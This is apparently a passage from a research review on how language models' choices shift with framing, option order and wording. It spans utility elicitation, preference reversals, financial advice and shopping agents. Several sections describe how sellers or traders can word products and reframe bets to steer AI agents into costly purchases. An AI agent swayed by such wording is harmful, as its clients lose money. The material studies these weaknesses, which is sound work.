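The steering method in *Framing Matters* combines a prompt telling the model to let its core values guide its judgement, a vector that pushes its internal state towards those values, and a final step that removes the directions that respond most to vividness and time. The method reduced framing-related changes from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral-7B.

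Steering requires access to the model's internal states, which most users of commercial models do not have. It can also damage the model's other abilities. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 other benchmarks, but Qwen lost 19.0 points when they steered it away from errors of judgement and 10.8 when they targeted its sensitivity to the order of options. Given these losses, and because steering in random directions also reduced biased answers, heavy steering may work partly by degrading the model.

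### More consistent choices can still be bad ones

*Framing Matters* also compared steered models' answers with reference answers, which measures quality separately from consistency. Steering raised accuracy on medical triage by 0.2 to 8.2 points compared with the framed prompts. On conflicts between personal obligations, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 16.5 points for Qwen to a loss of 18.8 points for Mistral. Steering made Mistral's decisions somewhat steadier overall, but the model often chose the wrong answer on these dilemmas.

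Choices between lotteries often have no reference answer, because the best option depends on the person who lives with the result. The leading reasoning models come close to maximising expected value, so they tend to prefer an 80% chance of 5,000 to a sure 3,500. Someone who needs 3,000 for this month's rent should probably take the sure amount, because the gamble has a one-in-five chance of paying nothing. A model that recommends the gamble however the choice is described is consistent but gives this person bad advice. Fine-tuning can change a model's attitude to risk, as the portfolio experiments showed, but someone first has to decide whose attitude the model should have.

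## What do inconsistent choices reveal about a model's preferences?

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices. Researchers now do the same with language models, asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers and building a ranking from thousands of answers. If the answers depend on the wording or the method of asking, the ranking may reflect the test as much as the model's preferences.

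### From pairwise choices to a utility scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. They gave each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. This format is called a forced choice because the model cannot say that it is indifferent.

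The researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and presented each pair of outcomes in both orders. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and testing them all would have required too many queries. The researchers started with a random selection, then concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.

Like McFadden's model of human choice, their formula adds random variation to utilities. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and its own spread σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

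P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If both spreads are 1 and the averages differ by 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. If the averages differ by 3, it does so 98% of the time. Random variation can therefore explain frequent reversals between close outcomes, but not between distant ones.

By this method, larger models looked more coherent. Their fitted utilities more accurately predicted choices not used in the fitting. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

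#### From utilities to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate how models trade one good for another. For each good, they fitted a curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. They concluded from these curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

These exchange rates are very sensitive to small errors in the utilities, so a modest framing effect can change them substantially even if the ranking stays the same. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap / a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of about 10 to 1. If different wording narrowed the gap to 0.65, the rate would fall to 3.7 to 1.

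When outcomes are uncertain, a model's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose a model is indifferent between a sure 40 and a payment of 100 if it rains. It may care only about expected value and think rain has a 40% chance, or it may have a square-root utility function and think rain has a 63% chance, since 0.63 × √100 ≈ √40. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used simulated choices to show that, at realistic sample sizes, choices reveal how closely the chooser follows expected utility but only weakly determine its beliefs and utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address this ambiguity by asking models for their probabilities as well as their choices, then estimating which costs the choices would minimise.

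### What averaging over order removes and hides

If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders removes this position bias from the ranking. Each outcome wins 50% of the time, so the formula gives the two outcomes equal average utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model picks option A regardless of which option is listed first, it is indifferent between the two and the format gives it no other way to show this. In their example, GPT-4o preferred a car to $1,000 and preferred $10,000 to the car, regardless of order. When the sum was $3,000, it picked whichever option was labelled A. Across many models, the fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better when the researchers averaged over both orders.

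The example shows that GPT-4o responds sensibly to the amount, but not that it is indifferent at $3,000. As in the portfolio tests, position bias can outweigh a real preference. Suppose a model's preference for outcome X adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing X, and its position bias adds 4 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option is labelled A. It picks X 99.6% of the time when X is A and 7.6% when X is B, for an average of 54%. Without the position bias, it would pick X 82% of the time. Buchanan and Foster's correction, which works with log-odds, would recover this preference.

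In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) treat the same behaviour as a failure rather than indifference. They test whether a model can compare any two options by letting it answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and the model fails if its choice changes when the order changes. This seems fairer than inferring indifference from a forced choice, because a model that can answer "Indifferent" doesn't need to answer "A" instead. Repeating the car example with "Indifferent" as an allowed answer would show whether GPT-4o uses it at $3,000.

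Averaging over wordings would hide how much a model's choices depend on the wording. A model that picks X 95% of the time under one wording and 5% under another has the same 50% average as a model that picks X half the time under both. But a user who uses only one wording will almost always get the same answer from the first model and a random answer from the second.

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether presentation changed the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the prompts into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, reworded the question and placed it after long passages of computer code. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions. But the rewording changed only the question ("Which of these choices would you select?"), so these checks didn't test whether describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss changes its utility.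 A strong correlation can also hide reversals between outcomes with similar utilities. Two sets of utilities that both place an asteroid strike far below a kayak and a horse will correlate strongly even if they put the kayak and the horse in a different order.

### Choosing one gamble but putting a higher price on the other

Procedure invariance requires that a chooser rank options the same way whether it picks between them, prices them or rates them. In the classic violation, people compare a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize to one with a low chance of a large prize. They often choose the safer gamble but ask a higher price for the riskier one.

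Suppose the safer gamble offers an 80% chance of 300 and the riskier one offers a 20% chance of 1,200, so both have an expected value of 240. Someone picks the safer gamble but says they would sell it for 230 and the riskier one for no less than 260. If these prices are what the gambles are worth to them, they value the riskier gamble more, which contradicts their choice.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, a 1979 experiment by David Grether and Charles Plott brought it to economists' attention. Collins and James (2015) note that the pattern survived that experiment's changes of method, although a later experiment made it less frequent. Such experiments usually obtain prices through a procedure that rewards honesty. The seller names a minimum price, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer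 is at least as high as the minimum, the seller sells at that price, so naming a false minimum can only lead to a worse deal.

#### Four recent models

A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same pattern. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values, and in others one gamble was modestly better. Eight further pairs were dominance checks, in which one gamble was plainly better.

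For each of 36 pairs of gambles, the experimenter asked the model three questions in separate conversations: which gamble it preferred, its selling price for the first, and its selling price for the second. Two of the three prompt formats stated the probabilities as decimals or fractions, and the third told the model that it owned the gambles. Four models answered each question ten times in every format, at both their lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

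The inconsistency rate is the probability that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices rank the gambles differently. Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons that favour it, with ties split evenly. The rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

For example, if c is 0.80 and v is 0.35, the disagreement rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 59%. However the choices and prices are matched up, the rate cannot be lower than |c − v| = 45%. The table shows the averages for the four models in the main format, which used decimals.

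| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

All four models were more consistent at their highest setting, with Claude improving the most and GPT-5.5 the least. The models rarely chose inconsistently on the dominance checks, so they could compare gambles when one was plainly better.

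The imbalance between the first two rows is more informative than the 48.4% total, which means little by itself because coin tosses would give 50%. Coin tosses would also make the two rows equal. The difference between the rows equals the average of c − v, so the models favoured the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often when choosing than when pricing. At the highest setting, the gap was still 20 points.

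#### A shift is not always a reversal

The averages don't show how often a model's usual choice contradicted its usual price. A model that, on every pair, chose the safer gamble 82% of the time and priced it higher 52% of the time would produce the same first three figures as the lowest setting in the table. Yet its usual choice and usual price would both favour the safer gamble, and its prices would only be noisier than its choices.

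Tied prices create a similar problem. A model that prices two equally valuable gambles the same and always picks the safer one is consistent, because someone who is indifferent may choose either. But splitting the ties evenly between the two possible price orders gives the model an inconsistency rate of 50%, all in the row for choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher. Results for each pair, with ties counted separately, would show how much of the total comes from actual reversals rather than ties.

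The experiment is good evidence that asking for a choice and asking for a price produce systematically different answers. Psychologists suggest that people show this pattern because naming a price in dollars draws their attention to the dollar prizes, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning. Models might do something similar, or they might have learned the pattern from published examples. Testing both explanations would require unfamiliar gambles and a rating scale that is not in dollars.

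### Prices for mugs and hotel rooms

The price a model names can also depend on whether it is buying or selling. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to acquire it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues tested small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families on everyday items such as a plain white mug. In one prompt, they told the model that it had just been given the item and asked for the lowest price it would accept. In another, they told the model that it didn't own the item and asked for the highest price it would pay.

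In every model tested, the average selling price was below the average buying price, the reverse of the human pattern. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B would sell for $5.17 and buy for $7.89. One possible explanation was that the model interpreted selling as getting rid of something unwanted. To test this, the researchers compared a prompt that framed the sale as disposing of the item with one in which the model had received the item as a gift and somebody asked to buy it. The selling price was $3.84 with the disposal prompt and only slightly higher, $4.13, with the gift prompt.

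Buying and selling prices can differ slightly because the seller starts out richer by one mug, but this would normally make the selling price higher, not lower. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful may name a fair price instead of pursuing their own interest. Models may also be estimating typical market prices. A new mug costs more in a shop than its owner can get for it second-hand, so a model that reported typical prices would also give a selling price below its buying price. Its answers would then reflect what it knows about markets and would not show how much it values a mug.

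#### Inferring a price from choices

Another method infers prices from a model's choices instead of asking for them. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose for a user between hotel rooms that differed in price and six features, including the view and access to a club. From 240 choices, they estimated how much each feature and each extra Hong Kong dollar (HK$) changed a room's utility. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of one dollar gives the model's implied willingness to pay for that feature. For example, if club access adds 1.2 units of utility and every HK$100 subtracts 0.1, access is worth HK$1,200.

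They then swapped the order of the two rooms in every question. The table shows the estimates before and after the swap, in HK$, with values from an earlier study of hotel guests for comparison.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 → 1,529 | 1,349 → 1,473 | 849 → 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 → 1,234 | 712 → 747 | 439 → 403 | 122 |
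| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 → 1,259 | 377 → 378 | 128 → 190 | 164 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 325 → 517 | 304 → 211 | 165 → 157 | 226 |

The order mattered, but less than the choice of model. In both orders, every model valued club access most among these features. The values of less important features were harder to estimate. GPT-4o's value for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 between the two orders, but the first figure came from an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

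Paraphrasing the prompts hardly affected Gemini's estimates. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's ranged so widely that some were negative. Stating prices in US dollars generally made less difference than paraphrasing. These results exclude four smaller models that Reusens and colleagues dropped after an initial screening because their choices depended heavily on order or implied a preference for paying more.

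Longer descriptions of a feature greatly increased its estimated value. The standard prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails. Leaving this out nearly halved the value of club access for all three models. Adding a sentence about celebrities' boats and sunsets roughly doubled the value of a harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. These results show that an estimated value applies to a feature as described in the prompt. They don't show inconsistent preferences, because the versions are not strictly equivalent. Breakfast is worth money, and a better view may be too.

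### One preference, several or none?

There are three ways to interpret a model whose choices conflict:

- It has one ranking, and its answers vary at random around it.
- It has several rankings, and the context determines which one it uses.
- It has no stable ranking and produces each answer from whatever the prompt emphasises.

If a model has a single ranking of the options, its choices should reverse mainly when the options are close in value, and it should usually choose the better option under every wording. If it uses different rankings in different contexts, its choices should be consistent within each context but differ predictably between contexts. If it has no stable ranking, even its choices under the same wording should often conflict with one another.

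#### Strong stochastic transitivity

A cycle is an obvious sign that choices don't fit one ranking, but strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter test. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. To pass, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two figures. A ranks further above C than B does, so random variation should reverse the choice less often. If the model picks A over C only 60% of the time, it fails the test, even though its majority choices still rank A above B and B above C.

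A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such a violation. Suppose a model uses the ranking ABC (A first, C last) in 60% of its answers and BCA in the other 40%. It picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C only 60% of the time. Mixing three rankings can produce a cycle. If a model uses ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

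*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the results of this test on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items. They were asked to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four versions of each prompt, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the items with randomly chosen letters.

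Some violations will appear by chance in any finite sample, so Chawla and colleagues fitted a single ranking to each model's choices and simulated new choices from it. The real violations were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. This held when they analysed each prompt version and order separately, so mixing different prompts cannot explain the result. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

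The violations varied greatly in size, so a single ranking can describe one model's choices very well but another's poorly. On average, the violations exceeded the simulated ones by 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B in the runaway-car task, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B in the city task.

#### Unequal noise can look like several rankings

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain their results. That conclusion holds only if the noise is the same for every item. The formula Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own spread, so it can violate the condition even with a single ranking. The table gives an example.

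| Outcome | Average utility | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

The formula predicts that A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. A has the highest average utility, but its utility varies so much that it often loses. Unequal noise cannot reverse a majority choice, so it cannot explain a true cycle like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

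Chawla and colleagues fitted a formula with up to five rankings, each used in some share of the answers. In most cases, it predicted choices left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements on the runaway-car and half-life tasks. In the runaway-car task, the estimated number of rankings in use was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for people. It was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, but that model also violated strong stochastic transitivity. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain its violations, possibly unequal noise.

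The extra rankings don't always represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had about three rankings of cities by population. Denver, the 19th-largest city, came third in two of them and 41st in the one the model used most. These differences came from factual errors, and similar errors could produce several rankings in a task about values.

#### How well each reading fits

Models seem to have at least some stable preferences. They choose consistently when one option is plainly better, and a utility function fitted to some of their choices can predict many of the others. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint responding to an influential earlier experiment, concludes only that models still have some way to go before they are fully coherent.

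Random variation around one ranking explains many reversals between close options, including some caused by position. It is a weaker explanation for the true cycles, and for gaps as large as the 62 points Chandramouli and Gernand found between gain and loss wording for GPT-4.1.

Several rankings would explain these patterns better, but the two kinds of evidence suggest different mechanisms for switching between them. Framing experiments show that the prompt can change which option a model favours. Chawla and colleagues found violations even when the prompt version and order stayed the same, so if their models use several rankings, chance must partly determine which one is used. A direct test would fit a separate ranking to a model's choices under each of two equivalent descriptions, then repeat both. If context selects the ranking, each description should produce its own distinct ranking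 again, whereas if chance selects it, both should produce the same mixture of rankings.

### Rankings that no frame reverses

Researchers can use inconsistent choices without settling which interpretation is correct. The economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008) treated the frame as part of the choice problem, alongside the available options. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) proposed a cautious way of judging what is better for a person whose choices depend on the frame. Under their rule, one option ranks above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If the person picks one option in some frames and the other in different frames when both are available, the two remain unranked.

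The 1,000/2,000 example shows how this works, with a third option added.

| Option | After a gift of 1,000 | After a gift of 2,000 | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | gain 500 for sure | lose 500 for sure | 1,500 |
| R | even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing | even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing | 2,000 or 1,000 |
| D | even chance of gaining 400 or nothing | even chance of losing 600 or 1,000 | 1,400 or 1,000 |

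If a model follows the usual human pattern, it ranks S first, then R, then D under gain wording, and R first, then S, then D under loss wording. S and R both rank above D under either wording, and only the order of S and R changes. The model's choices therefore leave S and R unranked, but anyone relying on them can still rule out D.

A utility function fitted to choices from both frames would hide the difference between them. If the model picks S over R 90% of the time under gain wording and 20% of the time under loss wording, the average is 55%. The fitted function would then show a slight preference for S, even though the model usually picks S under gain wording and R under loss wording.

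Having no ranking between S and R is also different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent chooser should prefer S if it pays 10 more. The model in the example would probably still choose S under gain wording and R under loss wording, because 10 is too little to offset the effect of the wording.

Varying the sure amount shows how much of the ranking depends on the frame. Under gain wording, a chooser with the simple square-root curve from the disease problem prefers the sure option to R if that option leaves more than 1,250. Under loss wording, the sure option must leave more than 1,750. The two frames therefore give the same ranking when the sure amount is above 1,750 or below 1,250. Between these limits the choice depends on the wording, so the options are unranked and the chooser's value for R is a range 500 wide instead of a single number.

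The method's results depend on which frames the tester includes. Adding a frame can remove rankings but never create them, so a sufficiently odd prompt could leave almost no options ranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be excluded, for example when the chooser has misunderstood the options. For a language model, a tester could exclude prompts that misstate the odds or add new facts, and keep those that describe exactly the same choice.

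Models' choices are also partly random, so requiring that they never pick the lower option would be too strict. A tester could instead rank one option above another if the model picks it clearly more than half the time in every frame. In the example, the tester would rank S above R if the model picked S 90% of the time in one frame and 70% in the other, but would leave them unranked if the shares were 90% and 20%. With shares of 90% and 52%, the tester would need more runs to decide.

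## What can go wrong when a model makes or advises on financial decisions?

Someone who relies on a model for financial decisions can lose money through its choices in three ways:

- The client's own wording changes the advice. Models became more cautious, for example, when users mentioned the chance that an investment would fail instead of the chance that it would succeed.
- Somebody else picks the wording. A seller writes the product description, and a shopping site decides which product comes first.
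- The client leaves something out, and the model fills the gap with its own attitude to risk or to waiting.

### Selling at 480 and buying back at 520

Suppose an agent manages a client's money and holds a ticket that pays 1,000 if a coin lands heads. A trader describes the ticket as paying 1,000 on heads, and the agent sells it for 480. The trader then offers the same ticket back, describing it as paying 1,000 unless the coin lands tails, and the agent buys it for 520. The agent now has the ticket it started with and 40 less in cash. If it began with 1,000 in cash, it has none left after 25 rounds.

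A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books in the probabilities that models state, including cases where a model gives the same event different probabilities under different names. An agent that puts heads at 52% under one description and 48% under another loses 0.04 for every unit staked, however the coin lands, or 40 on a ticket that pays 1,000. Because the loss grows with the stakes, the paper treats the test as a yes-or-no diagnosis, not a measure of harm.

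The agent's wealth limits the loss in practice. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a limit for forecasts that don't match their expected revisions. If D is the total variation distance between a forecast and its expected revision, the largest sure loss is D / (1 + D) of initial wealth, or about 3.8% for a distance of 0.04. That limit depends on the paper's betting rules and doesn't apply to the ticket, where the trader can repeat the exchange until the agent runs out of cash.

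Trading costs also help protect the agent, because the scheme makes no profit if each sale or purchase costs the trader more than 20. The trader must also control both descriptions and find an agent that doesn't remember its last sale. An agent that keeps a record of its trades can refuse to buy anything back for more than it received. Random variation in the agent's prices helps the trader even if the wording has no effect, because the trader can keep asking until the agent names a low selling price or a high buying price.

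Some models have given prices that would allow this. In the mug experiment by Tak and colleagues, one small model's selling price was $2.72 below its buying price, although it never traded. More commonly, a client could lose money in a single trade. If the ticket is worth 520 to the client and the agent sells it for 480, the client loses 40.

### Advice that depends on one answer

Financial advisers usually ask clients how much risk they are willing to take, but people don't answer consistently. In a survey of the same American households in 2007 and 2009, 41% chose a different one of the four options the second time. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how such changes affect advice from seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They gave the models the age, education, income and wealth of 800 of these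 households and asked what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model advised each household once with its 2007 risk answer and once with its 2009 answer, with all other details unchanged.

The recommended stock share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. For a client with $100,000 in savings, that would shift $24,000 to $35,000 into or out of stocks. Repeating an identical prompt moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

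This experiment does not test description invariance. A client who refuses all risk has told the adviser something different from a client who accepts an average amount, and the advice should respond. How strongly it should respond depends on how reliable the answer is. Bakshi and colleagues calculate this with a formula from classical test theory, the statistics of imperfect measurements:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²),

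where ρ is the correlation between people's two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is about 0.33. A change of one level in the answer should therefore move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by a third of a level.

By this benchmark, the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have. The calculation assumes that a model takes an answer at face value when the prompt calls it very reliable. It also treats every change between 2007 and 2009 as noise, although the financial crisis in between may have changed some people's attitudes. If ρ were 0.8, six of the models would still overreact by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the benchmark.

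Younger clients received the least stable advice. It swung by an average of 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 or over. The younger group changed their answers more often, and the models limited how much stock older clients could hold, whatever they answered.

### The price of an hour's wait in four languages

Changing the language of a request comes closer to changing only its description. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide for a user who has arrived at an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model would accept the wait half the time. The table shows these amounts for a 60-minute wait. In the prompt used for the second column, the user asks in the first person.

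| Model | English | English, first person | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
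| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

In English, Llama would make the user wait an hour for about a euro, but in Chinese it would turn down €1,000 for the same wait. Cedro and colleagues point out that the differences between languages don't follow the cost of living, although a user's language may hint at where they live and what their time is worth.

The estimates assume that a larger refund is always more attractive, which was not true for every model. DeepSeek tended to reject round sums such as €10 and €100. In at least one scenario, every model rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, and models often described such offers as suspicious. These models are about two years old, so the amounts are weak evidence about current ones.

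### Advice that depends on what the client already owns

A client's existing portfolio can also influence a model's advice. Suppose a client holds 60 in stocks and 40 in bonds, and stocks rise by 20%. The stocks are now worth 72, and their share of the portfolio has risen from 60% to about 64%. A client who still wants 60% in stocks should sell 4.8 of them and buy bonds.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 seldom recommends rebalancing. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for financial advice, then had the model answer these requests for simulated clients every year from the age of 22. When market returns changed the share of a client's portfolio held in stocks, the recommended share moved almost one-for-one with it, about twice as much as in data on real households. The model tended to explain how to invest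 new savings and left existing holdings alone. Stating the current portfolio in the prompt did not change this pattern, and neither did replacing the client's words with a structured request that set out their finances in full.

If trading is free, two clients with the same wealth can reach the same portfolios whatever they own now, so advice that depends on current holdings treats identical opportunities differently. But real clients may have to pay fees, or tax when they sell shares that have risen, which gives them a reason to leave a portfolio alone. The researchers also didn't compare clients who differed only in their current holdings, so their evidence of a failure of invariance is indirect.

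Beginning an otherwise identical prompt with "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered that year's recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 points. The two prompts state different facts about the client, so they are not equivalent descriptions. A single client would not notice the effect, because answers to the same prompt typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Differences between what men and women wrote had a larger effect of 0.96 points. Over a simulated working life, advice based on requests from women left clients with 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than advice based on requests from men.

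### What the model assumes when the client doesn't say

Only 34% of the people in that survey mentioned a dollar amount when they described their finances. Buchanan and Foster point out that a model's default preferences matter when a client delegates with incomplete instructions and the model answers directly. Their estimates of risk aversion differed nearly fourfold between models, so if a client says nothing about risk, the choice of model may determine how much risk they take.

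Models also have a default level of patience. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated which preferences would best explain GPT-5.2's advice and found an annual discount factor of 1.034. A factor above one means that later spending counts for more, so spending 20 years from now would count almost twice as much as spending today (1.034²⁰ ≈ 1.95). Few clients would endorse that. With the structured request, the factor fell to 0.99, and spending 20 years from now would count 18% less than spending today. That request also told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime financial planning, so the extra facts may not explain the whole change.

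Flawed advice can still be better than what a client does now. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while nearly all the simulated clients who followed the model's advice had more than that by age 30.

### A picture that should not matter

*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether irrelevant images affect investment choices. Eight GPT models chose between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either gains or loses $10. A good stock gains 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the models had to infer which kind it was from past payoffs. If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock's expected payoff in dollars is 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5. This exceeds the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%.

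Before each choice, each model saw an image, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described what the image brought to mind. The instructions said that the image had nothing to do with the investment, but the models still chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after positive images than after negative ones. The probabilities they stated hardly changed and stayed close to the correct values. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

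Zheng concludes that the models had the right answer but didn't use it when choosing. The order of the questions may explain part of this gap between the models' probabilities and their choices, because Zheng asked for the probabilities only after the models had chosen and been shown the payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image, the image influenced both the probability and the choice.

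The investment question never changed, so the experiment tests whether something irrelevant to the question affects the answer, not whether rewording the question does. A client might still face the same problem, for example if they tell a model about a bad day before asking where to put their savings.

### Turning a seller's sentence into a price

When a model shops for a client, sellers have a reason to find the wording that works best on it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much such wording is worth. They showed a model two products with matching specifications, ratings and prices, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point is the sentence's price-equivalent. Each product was listed first half the time and carried the sentence half the time.

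The table shows the price-equivalents of four sentences in descriptions of headphones, as percentages of the original price.

| Sentence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival says that 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0 |
| Best-selling model, with over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
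| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row compares equivalent descriptions, since a buyer who doesn't return the headphones keeps them. For a $130 pair, GPT-4o's premium is about $29 for a change of wording alone. GPT-4o paid no premium for two other equivalent changes, writing a percentage as a fraction and putting a rating on a different scale. The other three sentences add information, and a client may reasonably pay more for a product that experts recommend, if the claim is true.

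Like the values of hotel features, a price-equivalent depends on how strongly price affects the model's choices. A sentence that adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing a product offsets a 10% price increase if each 1% increase subtracts 0.1, but a 50% increase if each 1% subtracts only 0.02. Amazon's Nova Micro, which often bought the more expensive of two identical products, kept choosing some products that had a favourable sentence even at more than twice the price.

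The 22.3% figure is also less precise than it looks. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the "keep it" product 72% of the time, and that share fell by only about one percentage point for each 1% added to the price. A small error in the share could therefore move the estimate by several points. For coffee machines, the share never fell to half, even at the highest premium of 26%.

#### What a place on the list is worth

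The same method can measure the effect of list position as a price difference. The tester shows the model two identical products and raises the price of the first until the model chooses it half the time. The increase was at most 3.2% for models that responded strongly to price, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B.

Position can also affect which products a shopping agent chooses. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection by an estimated 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The site controls where products appear, and a client who sees only the final purchase can't tell that position affected the choice.

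Some errors cost money directly. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time. Sellers can also adapt to the models. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions using competitors' sales data, which raised a product's market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. They don't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of any new information in the descriptions.

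### Defaults and highlighted information

Designers of websites and forms often steer people by preselecting an option or making some information easier to find, which behavioural economists call nudging. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested nudges on models with a game in which the player chooses a basket of prizes. The contents are hidden, and the player can spend points to reveal them one cell at a time before choosing.

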